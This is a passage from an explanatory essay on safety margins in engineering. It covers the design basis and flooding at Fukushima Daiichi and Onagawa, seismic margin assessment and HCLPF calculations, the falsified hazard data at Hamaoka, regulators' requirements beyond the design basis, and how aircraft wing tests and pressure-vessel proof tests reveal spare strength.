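| 2008 | TEPCO's trial calculation for an earthquake off Fukushima | about 15 m |
| 11 March 2011 | the tsunami | 14–15 m |

The estimate jumped to 15 metres because one assumption changed. The civil engineers' method specified which undersea faults could produce a tsunami and included none on the deep trench off Fukushima. In the same year, 2002, a government research body concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along that trench. TEPCO tested this view in April and May 2008 by modelling a magnitude 8.3 earthquake. The water in the model reached about 15 metres, enough to flood the main buildings, according to IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*.

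TEPCO considered the calculation hypothetical, since the standard method did not include such a source and experts had not agreed on a model for one. In June 2009 it asked the civil engineers to study the question, and they had not finished by March 2011. TEPCO raised some pump motors to suit the 6.1-metre estimate but did nothing about the 15-metre one, and NISA did not press it to.

The main buildings had a respectable safety factor on paper, but the assumed wave was too low. The buildings stood on ground 10 metres high, 1.6 times the expected wave height of 6.1 metres and above the factor of 1.5 usual in aircraft. The original design assumed a wave of only 3.1 metres, so covering a 14-metre wave would have taken a factor of 4.5, far more than any ordinary code requires against flooding.

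At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck offshore. The three running reactors shut down automatically. The shaking cut off all outside power, and the emergency diesel generators started as intended. Nuclear fuel goes on producing heat after shutdown, so everything now depended on those generators and on batteries. A first wave of 4 to 5 metres arrived about 40 minutes later, and the 5.5-metre seawalls held it back. The second wave, ten minutes behind, went over them. The IAEA traces the losses in order:

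- The water wrecked the seawater pumps, which stood in the open on the shore. Ten of the site's 13 emergency generators needed seawater cooling and could not run for long without those pumps.
- It also entered the buildings and damaged generators and electrical equipment on the lower floors. Two of the three air-cooled generators stayed dry but became useless, because their switchgear was in a flooded basement.
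- In Units 1, 2 and 4 it reached the batteries and their panels as well. Within 15 minutes the operators of Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the pressure or water level in their reactors.

Only one generator kept working, an air-cooled one on a higher floor at Unit 6. Workers later connected it to Unit 5, and both reactors remained safe. Units 1 to 3 lost their cooling at different times over the next three days, and their fuel melted. The plant's blackout plan assumed that batteries would last eight hours and that operators could read their instruments. Trucks with mobile generators began to arrive that night, but TEPCO found almost no working switchgear to connect them to.

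The shaking also exceeded the design values, yet the IAEA found no sign that it had damaged the main safety features, and credits Japan's conservative approach to earthquakes. Designers had to allow for three times the static earthquake force in the ordinary building code, according to a technical volume of the same IAEA report, but the design had no comparable reserve for flooding.

NAIIC disagrees in part. It thinks the earthquake may have cracked a pipe in Unit 1 and caused a small coolant leak, and it cites workers who saw water escaping on the fourth floor before the tsunami. Nobody could enter the reactor containment to check. Even if there was a leak, it would help explain only one of the three meltdowns, and the loss of power is enough to explain all three.

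### Whether anyone could have known

The earthquake was far larger than anyone had proposed for that coast, as TEPCO says in its defence, and the IAEA confirms that Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 there credible. But TEPCO's own trial calculation reached 15 metres with a magnitude of only 8.3, so nobody had to foresee a magnitude 9 to see that the plant could flood. NAIIC found that TEPCO and NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, by Synolakis and Kânoğlu, blames a gross underestimate of the design earthquake.

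The defence that TEPCO followed accepted practice is stronger. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers notes that both the IAEA and the American nuclear regulator had cited its 2002 method. The society has since acknowledged that the experts behind the method failed to estimate the scale of the 2011 tsunami. An outsider who asked in 2010 whether the plant's design tsunami height came from a recognised method would have heard, correctly, that it did.

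TEPCO might not have finished a 15-metre seawall between 2008 and 2011, but it could have made smaller changes, such as sealing the rooms that held switchgear and batteries or moving some of the equipment uphill.

### Onagawa

Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant, further north, was closer to the epicentre. The IAEA (2012) sent a team there and reported a tsunami of 13.6 metres against a site level of 14.8 metres. Onagawa's margin against the actual tsunami was therefore 1.2 metres, a factor of only 1.09, well below the 1.6 that Fukushima Daiichi had on paper. All three Onagawa reactors shut down safely.

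The tsunami still flooded part of Unit 2. While Tohoku Electric was building Unit 3, the regulator introduced a rule that plants must measure the water level in their seawater intakes, and the company had to add sensors to the older units. The usual pit at Unit 2 had no room, so the company put them in a pit that held safety-related cooling pumps. The tsunami raised the pressure in the intake canal below and blew open the steel boxes around the sensors. Water came up through the pit floor, ran along a pipe trench into the reactor building's basement and got past watertight doors that sealed in only one direction.

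The water stood 2.5 metres deep in some rooms. Unit 2 lost one of its two main cooling trains and two of its three emergency generators. It still had outside power from one transmission line, and there was little heat to remove because the reactor was just starting up. The 1.2 metres of margin applied only to water coming over the ground, and the plant had no margin against water coming up through the intake. The opening that let the water in was there because of a rule with a different purpose.

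### How a design basis goes wrong

Short records are the most common problem. A tsunami with a return period of 1,000 years has a 90% chance of being absent from a 100-year record and a 67% chance of being absent from a 400-year one. A 400-year record without such an event rules out, with 95% confidence, only return periods shorter than about 130 years. The Fukushima site had no historical record of tsunami levels, and the designers took this as support for the 3.1-metre design basis.

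According to the IAEA, international practice in the 1960s and 1970s was already to take the largest earthquake on record, increase it, and assume it would strike at the nearest possible point. Experts could also look at similar coasts on the same ocean, such as Chile, which had a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in 1960, and Alaska, which had a 9.2 in 1964. If a design load equals or barely exceeds the largest event on record, the designers probably skipped these steps.

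Treating hazards as independent makes a bad combination look almost impossible. Suppose a site loses outside power for a day once in ten years and suffers a severe flood once in 1,000 years. If the two are independent, they fall on the same day about once in 3.7 million years. If one earthquake causes both, the combination is as frequent as the flood, once in 1,000 years. A safety analysis with this fault has a separate chapter for each hazard and none for hazards that occur together, or it considers problems at only one reactor at a time. Japanese practice combined the tsunami with high tide and no other hazard.

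A design basis can also be reasonable at first and become outdated. At Fukushima Daiichi, evidence against the old figure had been growing since 2002, but no Japanese rule required the owner to reassess it. The 2006 guidelines called for protection against tsunamis that might strike "very scarcely" during a plant's life, but gave no number. One sign of an outdated basis is a newer, higher estimate in the owner's files that has led only to further study. Another is a postponed deadline. NAIIC found that TEPCO had until June 2009 to check its plant against the new earthquake guidelines and quietly moved the deadline to January 2016.

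Climate change makes the return period less reliable because the formula assumes the same chance every year. As the sea rises and heavy rain becomes heavier, a flood level that once had a 1% annual chance may come to have a 2% chance. That raises the chance of at least one such flood in 30 years from 26% to 45%, even though the wall is the same height and still labeled "100-year". A reviewer can check which years the underlying data cover. If the data ended decades ago and nobody has added a projection for the structure's remaining life, the label reflects a past climate.

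### A basis reopened: Hamaoka

Japan replaced NISA in 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose 2013 rules require plant owners to re-evaluate earthquake and tsunami hazards. The authority's hardest recent case is the Hamaoka plant, on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. In September 2023 it approved the estimate by the plant's owner, Chubu Electric, that the strongest shaking there would be 1,200 gal, or about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity. According to The Straits Times' *Central Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks*, a whistleblower reported in February 2025 that the company might have used different data from those it had presented.

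The regulator confirmed the falsification and in January 2026 scrapped its review of two reactors. Its chairman said the screening would have to start over, including the parts already approved, or might end in rejection, according to Associated Press' *Japan’s nuclear watchdog halts plant’s reactor safety screening over falsified data* (2026). In September an outside panel found that the company had manipulated the data for years to meet requirements. The president and chairperson resigned and the company withdrew its applications, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026). The regulator is also considering criminal penalties for false statements in applications, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Criminal Penalties for N-Plant Data Fraud*.

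For more than two years, Hamaoka had a hazard figure that the regulator had examined and accepted but that nobody should have relied on. The correction began with a tip from outside. Applying a safety factor to the 1,200 gal, however large, would not have removed the error.

### Where the list has to stop

Defenders of a modest design basis reply that it must stop somewhere, because no one can build a plant to survive every imaginable event. They add that after any disaster it is easy to name the height that would have been enough. They are right, and regulators have two ways to justify where they stop.

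A design basis can exclude events because they are rare. The American Nuclear Society says that plants in the United States are designed for the worst natural events known or estimated to have happened in the last 10,000 years, and concludes that a flood so far beyond the design basis should not happen there. A single plant has a 0.5% chance of a 10,000-year event in 50 years, but across 60 separate sites, the chance that at least one has a worse event in that time is 26%. A cut-off that is sensible for each owner can therefore still leave a country with a fair chance that an event will exceed it somewhere.

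The other is cost. In the United States, the regulator may order an existing plant to go beyond adequate protection only if the safety gain is substantial and justifies the expense. Suppose a flood accident would cost $200 billion and a plant has 40 years left to run. A $200 million wall that cuts the annual chance of the accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 avoids an expected loss of 0.00009 × 40 × $200 billion, or $720 million, so it is worth building. Spending another $200 million to reach 1 in a million would avoid an expected loss of only $72 million, so a regulator could reasonably decline to require it.

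Both arguments need an honest and competent estimate of frequency. If the engineers misjudged the sea and the first wall actually leaves the annual chance at 1 in 10,000, a second wall that cuts it tenfold is also worth $720 million. The original 3.1 metres at Fukushima Daiichi was the highest reading on a gauge, with no estimate of its frequency, so nobody could have said what risk the regulator was accepting by requiring no more.

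When TEPCO did consider probabilities, it used them inconsistently. NAIIC found that it cited a low calculated probability as a reason to do nothing about large tsunamis, but also argued that such calculations were too uncertain to act on. Uncertainty about how often an event occurs is a reason to examine what happens just above the cut-off. At Fukushima Daiichi, a wave slightly higher than the 10-metre ground could reach the generators, switchgear and batteries of several reactors at once.

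## Measuring strength beyond the design basis

A nuclear plant that complies with its licence should shut down safely after its design earthquake, but the licence does not establish whether it would also do so in shaking twice as strong. In 1984 and 1985, a panel of experts supported by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed a method called seismic margin assessment to find out. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, soon developed its own version. According to *An overview of seismic margin assessments for nuclear power plants*, by Kennedy, Campbell and Kassawara, the EPRI version has two aims: to find a level of shaking at which engineers can still be confident that the core will survive, and to find the weak links that set the limit.

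### The steps before the calculation

Analysts first choose a review earthquake, the level of shaking they will check the plant against. It is normally stronger than the design earthquake. For plants that had to reassess their hazards after Fukushima, NRC's *Guidance on Performing a Seismic Margin Assessment* (2012) uses the higher of the original design value and the new site estimate at each frequency of vibration.

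The analysts then list everything the plant needs to stop the nuclear reaction, cool the fuel and reach a stable state. The equipment has to keep working for 72 hours, or longer if the plant takes longer to stabilise. The analysts must assume that the earthquake cuts off outside power and that nobody can restore it.

Next, a team of three to five engineers walks through the plant to inspect the equipment as installed. They set aside whatever is plainly strong enough, such as manual valves, and concentrate on the rest. According to Kennedy and colleagues, equipment fails most often at its anchorage, the bolts and welds that hold it in place. An electrical cabinet that passed every test on a shaking table may still fail in an earthquake if it is badly bolted down.

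### Fragility curves and HCLPF

For each remaining item, the engineers estimate a fragility curve, which gives the probability that the item fails at each level of shaking. The usual curve is lognormal and needs three numbers:

- **Am** is the median capacity, the shaking at which the item has an even chance of failing.
- **βR** measures randomness. Two earthquakes with the same peak acceleration can differ in other ways and do different amounts of damage.
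- **βU** measures how uncertain the engineers are about Am itself, because their models and data are imperfect. Better tests can reduce βU but not βR.

βR and βU are both standard deviations of the natural logarithm of capacity, so a higher value means a wider spread and less strength that engineers can count on. The reliability index is also written β, but a higher reliability index means a safer structure.

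Engineers summarise the curve with one figure, the HCLPF, short for "high confidence of low probability of failure". It is the shaking at which they have 95% confidence of at most a 5% chance of failure:

HCLPF = Am exp[−1.65(βR + βU)]

The 1.65 is there because 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.65 standard deviations below the average.

Suppose a plant has a design earthquake of 0.2 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, and relies on a water tank with Am = 0.9 g, βR = 0.24 and βU = 0.32. The engineers can be 95% confident that the tank's true median capacity is at least 0.9 × exp(−1.65 × 0.32), or 0.53 g. If the median is only 0.53 g, the tank has a 5% chance of failing at 0.53 × exp(−1.65 × 0.24), or 0.36 g. The HCLPF is therefore about 0.36 g, 1.8 times the design earthquake.

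A shortcut merges the two spreads into one, βC = √(βR² + βU²), which is 0.40 for the tank. The HCLPF is then roughly the point where this single curve reaches a 1% chance of failure, Am exp(−2.33βC), or 0.35 g. The single curve also gives the tank's chance of failure at other levels of shaking:

| Peak shaking | Multiple of design earthquake | Chance that the tank fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 g | 1 | about 1 in 12,000 |
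| 0.36 g | 1.8 | 1% |
| 0.5 g | 2.5 | 7% |
| 0.9 g | 4.5 | 50% |
| 1.5 g | 7.5 | 90% |

The tank will probably survive four times its design earthquake, but the engineers can be confident only that it will survive 1.8 times. Much of the difference comes from what they don't know. If perfect data confirmed the median and reduced βU to zero, the HCLPF would rise to 0.61 g, about three times the design earthquake, without any change to the tank.

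Salmon and Whittaker (2015) observe in *Including Correlated Failure Modes in Seismic Fragilty Analysis* that many design engineers dislike estimating medians and spreads. Engineers can instead calculate the HCLPF directly from an ordinary strength calculation with cautious inputs, such as the minimum material strength in the code.

### Finding the weakest path

Analysts can use the "min-max" rule to derive a plant's HCLPF from those of its individual items. If the plant needs every item in a group, the group's HCLPF is the lowest one in it. If any one item is enough, the group's HCLPF is the highest one. The plant's HCLPF is the lowest among all the failure sequences that lead to core damage.

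Suppose the plant needs the tank (0.36 g), a battery (0.5 g) and either of two pumps (0.45 g and 0.6 g). Because either pump is enough, the pair counts as 0.6 g, and the tank limits the plant to 0.36 g. If the owner strengthens the tank to 0.7 g, the plant's HCLPF rises only to 0.5 g, because the battery then limits it.

The rule can overstate capacity when several items are about equally weak. If a plant needs ten items and each has a 1% chance of failing at 0.36 g, the rule gives 0.36 g for the group. But if the items fail independently, the chance that at least one fails at 0.36 g is nearly 10%. Salmon and Whittaker simulated a component with two failure modes, such as a battery rack that can tear loose from its anchors or buckle. In one case, the capacities for the two modes were only weakly correlated and their medians were within 5% of each other. The weaker mode alone gave 4.3 failures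 per 100,000 years, and both together gave 5.7. The second mode made almost no difference when its median was much higher.

The NRC prefers a longer calculation that combines the full curves at each level of shaking. This calculation can also include operator errors and random equipment failures, which the traditional min-max rule leaves out.

In EPRI's method, analysts instead assess the whole plant by looking for a set of equipment that is sufficient for a safe shutdown. Kennedy and colleagues advise choosing the set whose margin will be easiest to demonstrate. This shows efficiently that a plant has a strong route to safety, but it reveals little about the other routes. About two-thirds of American plants used the method in a review of external hazards that began in 1991. The NRC ruled it out for the reassessments after Fukushima.

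### An example from a reactor design

The *AP1000 Design Control Document* applies the method to a Westinghouse reactor with a design earthquake of 0.3 g. The plant had to reach an HCLPF of 0.5 g.

| Item | Median capacity | βC | Listed HCLPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulators on outside power lines | 0.2 g | 0.35 | 0.09 g |
| Weld on the pressurizer's upper support | 1.02 g | 0.31 | 0.50 g |
| Core assembly, including fuel | 1.5 g | 0.51 | 0.5 g |
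| Steam generator support columns | 1.14 g | 0.33 | 0.54 g |
| Pipe supports | 3.3 g | 0.61 | 0.81 g |

The insulators are by far the weakest item, but they do not limit the plant's HCLPF because the plant can shut down without outside power. When the power fails, the control rods drop into the core and the valves of the main emergency cooling systems open without any signal. Several items, including the weld and the core assembly, limit the plant's HCLPF to 0.5 g, exactly the required value.

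The core assembly's median is almost 50% higher than the weld's, yet the table lists the same HCLPF for both. The core assembly's figures come from generic data with a wide spread, whereas the analysts calculated figures specifically for the weld. The document's formula gives an HCLPF of 0.46 g for the core assembly, although the table lists 0.5 g. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either number, but only the listed value meets the pass mark.

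All these figures describe a plant's design. The document requires another check after construction, because the installed equipment may differ from the specifications.

### Two plants shaken beyond their design

On 16 July 2007, a strong earthquake hit TEPCO's seven-reactor Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant on Japan's west coast. On 23 August 2011, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck about 11 miles from Dominion's two-reactor North Anna plant in Virginia. Both earthquakes far exceeded the plants' design values.

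| Plant | Highest recorded horizontal acceleration at the reactor foundations | Design value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Unit 1 | 0.69 g | 0.28 g | 2.5 |
| North Anna | 0.26 g | 0.12 g | 2.2 |

At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, four reactors shut down automatically, three from full power and one during startup. TEPCO recorded 1,275 incidents, but only ten were serious enough to report, and very little radioactivity escaped. An IAEA team concluded that the plant had behaved safely, and Nuclear Engineering International quotes the team's finding of "no visible significant damage" to safety-related structures and equipment.

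According to an NRC account, the emergency diesel generators at North Anna started, but operators had to shut one down after it developed a coolant leak. NRC's *The North Anna Earthquake* (2012) reports that inspectors found no damage to safety equipment from the shaking.

The spare strength came from many cautious choices whose effects multiply. Suppose the steel is 1.2 times as strong as its specified minimum, the code's formula understates the part's strength by another factor of 1.2, and the designers overestimated the shaking inside the building by a factor of 1.3. A part that can bend before it breaks also absorbs energy, and both Kennedy and colleagues and the AP1000 analysts allow a conservative factor of 1.25 for this. The product is 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.25, or about 2.3. In a company statement, Dominion's chief nuclear officer similarly credited the seismic, thermal and mechanical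 stress margins in North Anna's piping, equipment and structures, which "add up to form multiple layers of strength and safety". At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Japan's threefold rule for static earthquake forces probably helped too.

The ratio of 2.2 overstates how severely the earthquake tested North Anna, so Kashiwazaki-Kariwa is the better evidence. Peak acceleration is only a rough guide to damage, and Kennedy and colleagues note that a small earthquake with brief, high-frequency shaking can do less damage than expected from its peak. According to World Nuclear News' *Minimal earthquake damage at North Anna*, the plant's design values were much higher than 0.12 g between 2 and 10 hertz, where most earthquake damage occurs.

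In both cases, the margin made up for a design earthquake that was too small, so it was no longer available to cover the problems the designers had in mind, such as weak materials or poor workmanship. If Unit 1 had contained a badly made support with half its intended strength, the factor of about 2.3 in the example above would have fallen below 1.2, far short of the 2.5 needed.

Surviving the earthquake also did not show that North Anna was fit to run again. Petitioners argued to the NRC that the plant was now in an "unanalyzed condition" because the earthquake had exceeded the basis of its licence. Their concern was reasonable, since an earthquake can leave damage that a quick inspection misses. The official in charge said that Dominion "had to prove" to the NRC that the reactors' safety systems had no functional damage. The NRC kept both reactors shut until it accepted Dominion's evidence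 in November.

### Cliff edges

The water tank's chance of failure rises gradually with stronger shaking. Other systems have a cliff edge, a point past which a small increase in demand causes a large jump in damage.

Suppose a flood barrier has a median capacity of 10 metres. Surveyors can measure its height closely, so βC is only 0.03 and the HCLPF is 10 × exp(−2.33 × 0.03), or 9.3 metres. A flood 20% above the HCLPF, at 11.2 metres, would almost certainly get over the barrier. The tank, by contrast, has only a 3% chance of failing when shaking exceeds its HCLPF by 20%. A report that gives an HCLPF therefore also has to describe what happens just above it.

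Floods tend to have cliff edges because water does little harm until it reaches the top of a wall or the bottom of a door. Once inside, it spreads across the whole floor and reaches the spare pumps and switchboards along with the ones in use, as it did at Fukushima Daiichi. Most electrical equipment fails as soon as it is under water, unlike steel, which can bend a long way before it breaks.

Shaking can also produce cliff edges. Wet, sandy ground may suddenly lose its strength (liquefaction). A column that buckles has much less reserve than one that stretches. Designers can make a flood's cliff edge less severe by putting backup equipment on different levels or in separate watertight rooms, so that rising water disables one set at a time.

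### What regulators ask for beyond the design basis

After Fukushima, the European Union put its nuclear plants through "stress tests". Operators had to consider earthquakes, floods, the loss of all power, the loss of cooling water, and both losses together. According to the Bundesumweltministerium's *The European stress tests*, they were supposed to identify each site's margin beyond the design basis and the point at which the plant would lose a vital function such as core cooling.

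Many of the answers relied on compliance. ONR (2011), the British nuclear regulator, found that British operators had concentrated on showing that their plants met modern standards for design-basis events rather than on calculating margins in detail. ENSREG (2012), the group of European regulators that ran the tests, judged the checks against the design basis good but found difficulties and inconsistency in the work on margins and cliff edges. According to NS Energy, a few countries measured how far their plants were from a cliff edge, while most claimed only in general terms that the margins were sufficient.

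Greenpeace's *Critical Review of EU Stress Test* (2012) objected that the tests left out ageing and design faults. This is a serious gap because both reduce capacity, so a margin calculated from the drawings of a 30-year-old plant may no longer exist. The tests did lead to physical changes in some countries. In 2012 France's regulator, ASN, ordered measures to make plants more robust in extreme situations, beyond their existing margins. ASN's *Closure Report of the Stress Tests NAcP* (2020) sets out how the operator, EDF, responded.

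The IAEA's safety standards for new plants require designers to consider "design extension conditions", accidents more severe than the design-basis accidents or involving additional failures. Designers may use realistic assumptions for these conditions instead of the cautious ones required for the design basis. The standards also require enough margin against natural hazards beyond the design level to protect the equipment ultimately needed to prevent a large release of radioactivity.

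The United States took a different approach for its existing plants. NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) added section 50.155 to Title 10 of the federal regulations. Plants must keep equipment and procedures ready to cool the core and the spent fuel and to preserve the containment after an extreme event (Southeast Compact Commission, *NRC to Issue Final Rule for Mitigating Severe Events at U.S. Reactors*, 2019). These measures are like the lifeboats in Hansson's example, because the rule does not require the plant itself to withstand anything stronger than before.

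The commissioners approved the rule by three votes to two, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. They removed a requirement that would have tied the rule to the new estimates of earthquakes and floods, according to NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis*. As a result, plants have to protect the emergency equipment only against natural events as severe as the original design basis. If that basis is too low, one flood could disable both the plant and its emergency equipment. NRC deals with the new estimates separately, and its *Issue 199* explains that a plant must do more detailed evaluations if its re-evaluated hazard exceeds its design basis.

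For new reactors, however, the United States expects a numerical margin. Xu (2011), in *Guidance on Probabilistic-Risk-Assessment-Based Seismic Margin Assessments for New Reactors*, explains that the HCLPF of the whole plant should be at least 1.67 times the design earthquake. A company that wants to build a reactor must show that this margin still holds at its site, and the licensee must verify it for the finished plant before loading fuel.

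The NRC's commissioners compromised on a factor of "approximately one and two-thirds". The agency's staff, in *Policy, Technical, and Licensing Issues* (1993), had wanted a factor of 2, while EPRI had proposed 1.5 to match existing plants. The staff replied that an analysis that stopped at 1.5 could miss weaknesses that appear only in stronger shaking.

### Whether a required margin is only a higher minimum

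Sceptics can say that a required margin only raises the minimum, because designers will build to the required 1.67 and a compliant plant will again have an unknown amount of strength to spare. The AP1000's HCLPF of exactly 0.50 g seems to support this.

The exact match may reflect the analysis more than the design. A second method gave 0.6 g for the pressurizer weld, but the analysts used the lower value, 0.5 g. They also assigned 0.5 g to all the electrical equipment. Once a plant has passed, nobody has much reason to pay for a more precise estimate, so the listed figure can be well below the real strength.

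A higher minimum is still worth having. The following table assumes that a plant only just meets the requirement and has an overall βC of 0.4.

| Required HCLPF, as a multiple of the design earthquake | Chance of core damage in the design earthquake | Chance in shaking 2.5 times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 in 10,000 | 15% |
| 1.67 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 2 | 2 in 100,000 | 4% |

The last column uses the ratio recorded at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. A plant that only just met the American requirement would probably survive such an earthquake, but its 9% chance of core damage is high.

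An ordinary strength rule covers one part at a time, while the 1.67 requirement applies to the whole plant. To comply, designers must identify the parts that limit the plant's strength. An owner who knows that a single weld sets the limit can reinforce that weld.

The sceptics are right that this information is lost if the analysis stops at the pass mark. In the American reviews of the 1990s, analysts could use a single stand-in for all items that were at least as strong as the review earthquake. At several plants the stand-in dominated the results, so the reviews could not identify the equipment that mattered most. The 2012 guidance therefore allows analysts to skip the detailed calculation only for much stronger items, for example those with an HCLPF of 2.5 times the review earthquake. If one of these items still turns out to limit the plant's strength, the analysts must calculate the item's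 actual strength and run the analysis again.

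## Reading what a test shows about spare strength

Seismic reviews rely mostly on calculation, but engineers can also test a real wing, tank or car by loading it. If it survives the required load, they know only that it is at least that strong. To find out how much stronger it is, they have to increase the load until something breaks. That result applies only to the failure mode they tested, and they have to apply a different load to learn about any other.

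### Breaking a wing

Aircraft rules use two levels of load. Limit load is the highest that designers expect in service, and ultimate load is limit load multiplied by a safety factor. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets that factor at 1.5 for large airliners in section 25.303. Section 25.305 requires the structure to carry limit load without harmful permanent bending, and ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. Under section 25.307, a manufacturer may rely on analysis alone only for kinds of structure on which the method has proved reliable. Otherwise it must also run tests. A Boeing executive told Hoversten, an editor at Air & Space magazine, that the basis of certification is "analysis supported by test".

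Sieker (2012), in *QF 32 and the Airbus A380*, gives the limit load for all large airliners with flaps retracted as 2.5 g, or 2.5 times the aircraft's weight. Ultimate load is 1.5 times that, or 3.75 g. Normal flight reaches at most about 1.3 g, so a compliant airliner can take almost three times the highest load of normal flight, but only 1.5 times the load of the most severe manoeuvre in the rules.

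The factor of 1.5 goes back to 1930. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, find no statistical basis for it. Engineers inferred it from aeroplanes already flying safely, much as the American building code's targets were later taken from existing buildings. In 1978 Muller and Schmid, two US Air Force engineers, noted a tendency to challenge the factor to make airframes lighter, but expected that a factor of safety would still be needed because it covered so many contingencies.

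| Aircraft | Year of test | Highest load reached (limit load = 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777 | 1995 | 1.54 | wings broke |
| Airbus A380 | 2006 | about 1.45 | wing broke |
| Boeing 787 | 2010 | 1.50 | Boeing stopped the test |
| Boeing 777X | 2019 | 1.48 | fuselage ruptured |

The figure for the 777 comes from Boeing's film of the test, *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*. The wings were 54% stronger than limit load required, but less than 3% stronger than the rule required. All three structures that broke did so within about 3% of 1.5 times limit load. Extra strength adds weight, which increases fuel use on every flight, so designers try to meet the requirement without exceeding it by much.

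The 787 may or may not be stronger than the others. Boeing raised the load on the complete aircraft to 150% of limit load and then eased the wings back down. Breaking composite wings can release unhealthy fibres, according to AviationPros' *Boeing 777X's Fuselage Split Dramatically During September Stress Test*. Boeing did break a separate 50-foot wing box, about half the span of one wing. FlightGlobal reports that engineers raised the load in steps of 10% to 130% of limit load, then increased it steadily past 150% until the box failed. That test measured the strength of the box, but not of the fuselage or the complete aircraft.

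### Approval after a failed test

The A380 wing ruptured between the two engines as the load rose from 1.45 to 1.5 times the limit load, according to ATW's *Other News* (2006). Airbus said the wing needed "refinements" but no redesign, as AVweb's *Airbus Says A380 Wing Failure No Big Deal* reported. The company added about 30 kilograms of reinforcement and used its test data to show by analysis that the stronger wing would carry 1.5 times the limit load. European and American authorities certified the aircraft in December 2006.

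The 777X failed in a different place, at 1.48 times limit load, when the aluminium skin under the fuselage, just behind the wing, buckled and tore. The rupture spread up the side of the aircraft and blew out a passenger door. By then Boeing had bent the wings upward by more than 28 feet, compared with about 9 feet in normal flight, and had pressurised the cabin to about 10 pounds per square inch, which this test does not normally require. A safety engineer at the Federal Aviation Administration told the Seattle Times, whose report AviationPros carried, that a rupture so close to the target barely counted as a failure. The engineer expected Boeing to reinforce the weak area and prove by analysis that this covered the missing 1%.

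This is a reasonable way to close a gap of 1%, because engineers can correct their model with measurements taken up to 1.48. But the analysis can show only that the reinforced area is strong enough. Once that area is stronger, another part becomes the weakest, and the test showed only that this part could survive 1.48.

The failed test was more useful for judging spare strength than a pass would have been. If the fuselage had held for three seconds at 1.5 times limit load, Boeing would have passed the test and might never have learned which part would break first.

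### What one wing shows about a fleet

Manufacturers usually break one airframe and then sell hundreds. Since wings vary in strength, breaking one gives only a single point on the distribution.

Suppose the strength of wings of one type has a standard deviation of 5%, as with structural steel, and the one test specimen breaks at 1.54. Nobody knows whether that wing was a strong or a weak example. The difference between two wings has a standard deviation of √2 × 5%, or about 7%, which is 0.11 on this scale. For any other wing in the fleet, that gives these chances:

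- **Breaking below 1.5:** (1.54 − 1.5) / 0.11 is about 0.37 standard deviations, so the chance is about 36%.
- **Breaking below limit load:** (1.54 − 1) / 0.11 is about 5 standard deviations, so the chance is about 1 in 3 million.

Testing one specimen therefore gives strong evidence that the fleet can carry limit load, but weak evidence that every wing would reach 1.5 times that load. It is also a good way to find design faults, since every aircraft built to the same drawings shares them. The weak spot under the 777X's fuselage was probably a design fault.

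The calculation assumes that manufacturers build every wing properly and that wings stay as good as new. A test on a new airframe can't show a bad batch of rivets in the fortieth aircraft, or corrosion after 20 years. It also shows little about fatigue, which destroyed two Comet airliners in 1954. Some years after the A380 entered service, inspectors found cracks in brackets on its wing ribs. According to The Conversation, Europe's aviation regulator warned that the cracks could weaken the structure, and Airbus replied that the ribs were not a main load-bearing structure.

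American rules for small aircraft partly allow for such differences. The current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires a manufacturer to apply an additional factor to any part whose strength varies appreciably because of how it is made or inspected, or that is likely to deteriorate before its normal replacement.

### Testing every unit

Makers of boilers and gas tanks give every vessel a proof test before it leaves the factory, using a load that a sound vessel easily survives. Under the main American code, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, the maker normally fills the vessel with water and raises the pressure to at least 1.3 times the maximum working pressure, or more if the vessel will run hot. The usual European multiple is 1.43. Water is safer than gas because it stores little energy when compressed, so a vessel that fails leaks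 or splits but rarely explodes.

The multiple can't be much higher, because the test would then damage good vessels. The American code keeps the stress at working pressure below two-thirds of the yield stress, the level at which steel starts to stretch permanently. A test at 1.3 times working pressure can therefore take the steel to 1.3 × 2/3, or 87%, of yield, and a test at 1.5 times would take it to yield.

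The code also limits the working stress to the steel's breaking strength divided by 3.5. A sound vessel with a working pressure of 10 bar should therefore burst at roughly 35 bar or more. If a bad weld halves its strength, it will burst at about 17.5 bar, so it will still pass the American test at 13 bar and the European one at 14.3 bar. A defect must remove about 60% of the vessel's strength before the vessel fails these tests.

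A buyer thus has direct evidence about the tank she is buying, which an airline does not have about its wings. But the test shows only that the tank held 1.3 times its working pressure that day. She has to infer most of the reserve up to 35 bar from the design and the quality of the welding.

### Hitting a car in a different place

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has rated cars in crash tests since 1995. In its first test, a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hit a deformable barrier with the driver's-side 40% of its front. By 2012 nearly every new car did well in this test and in the federal government's own, according to MotorwayAmerica's *Most luxury cars tested fail new 'overlap frontal crash' tests* (2012).

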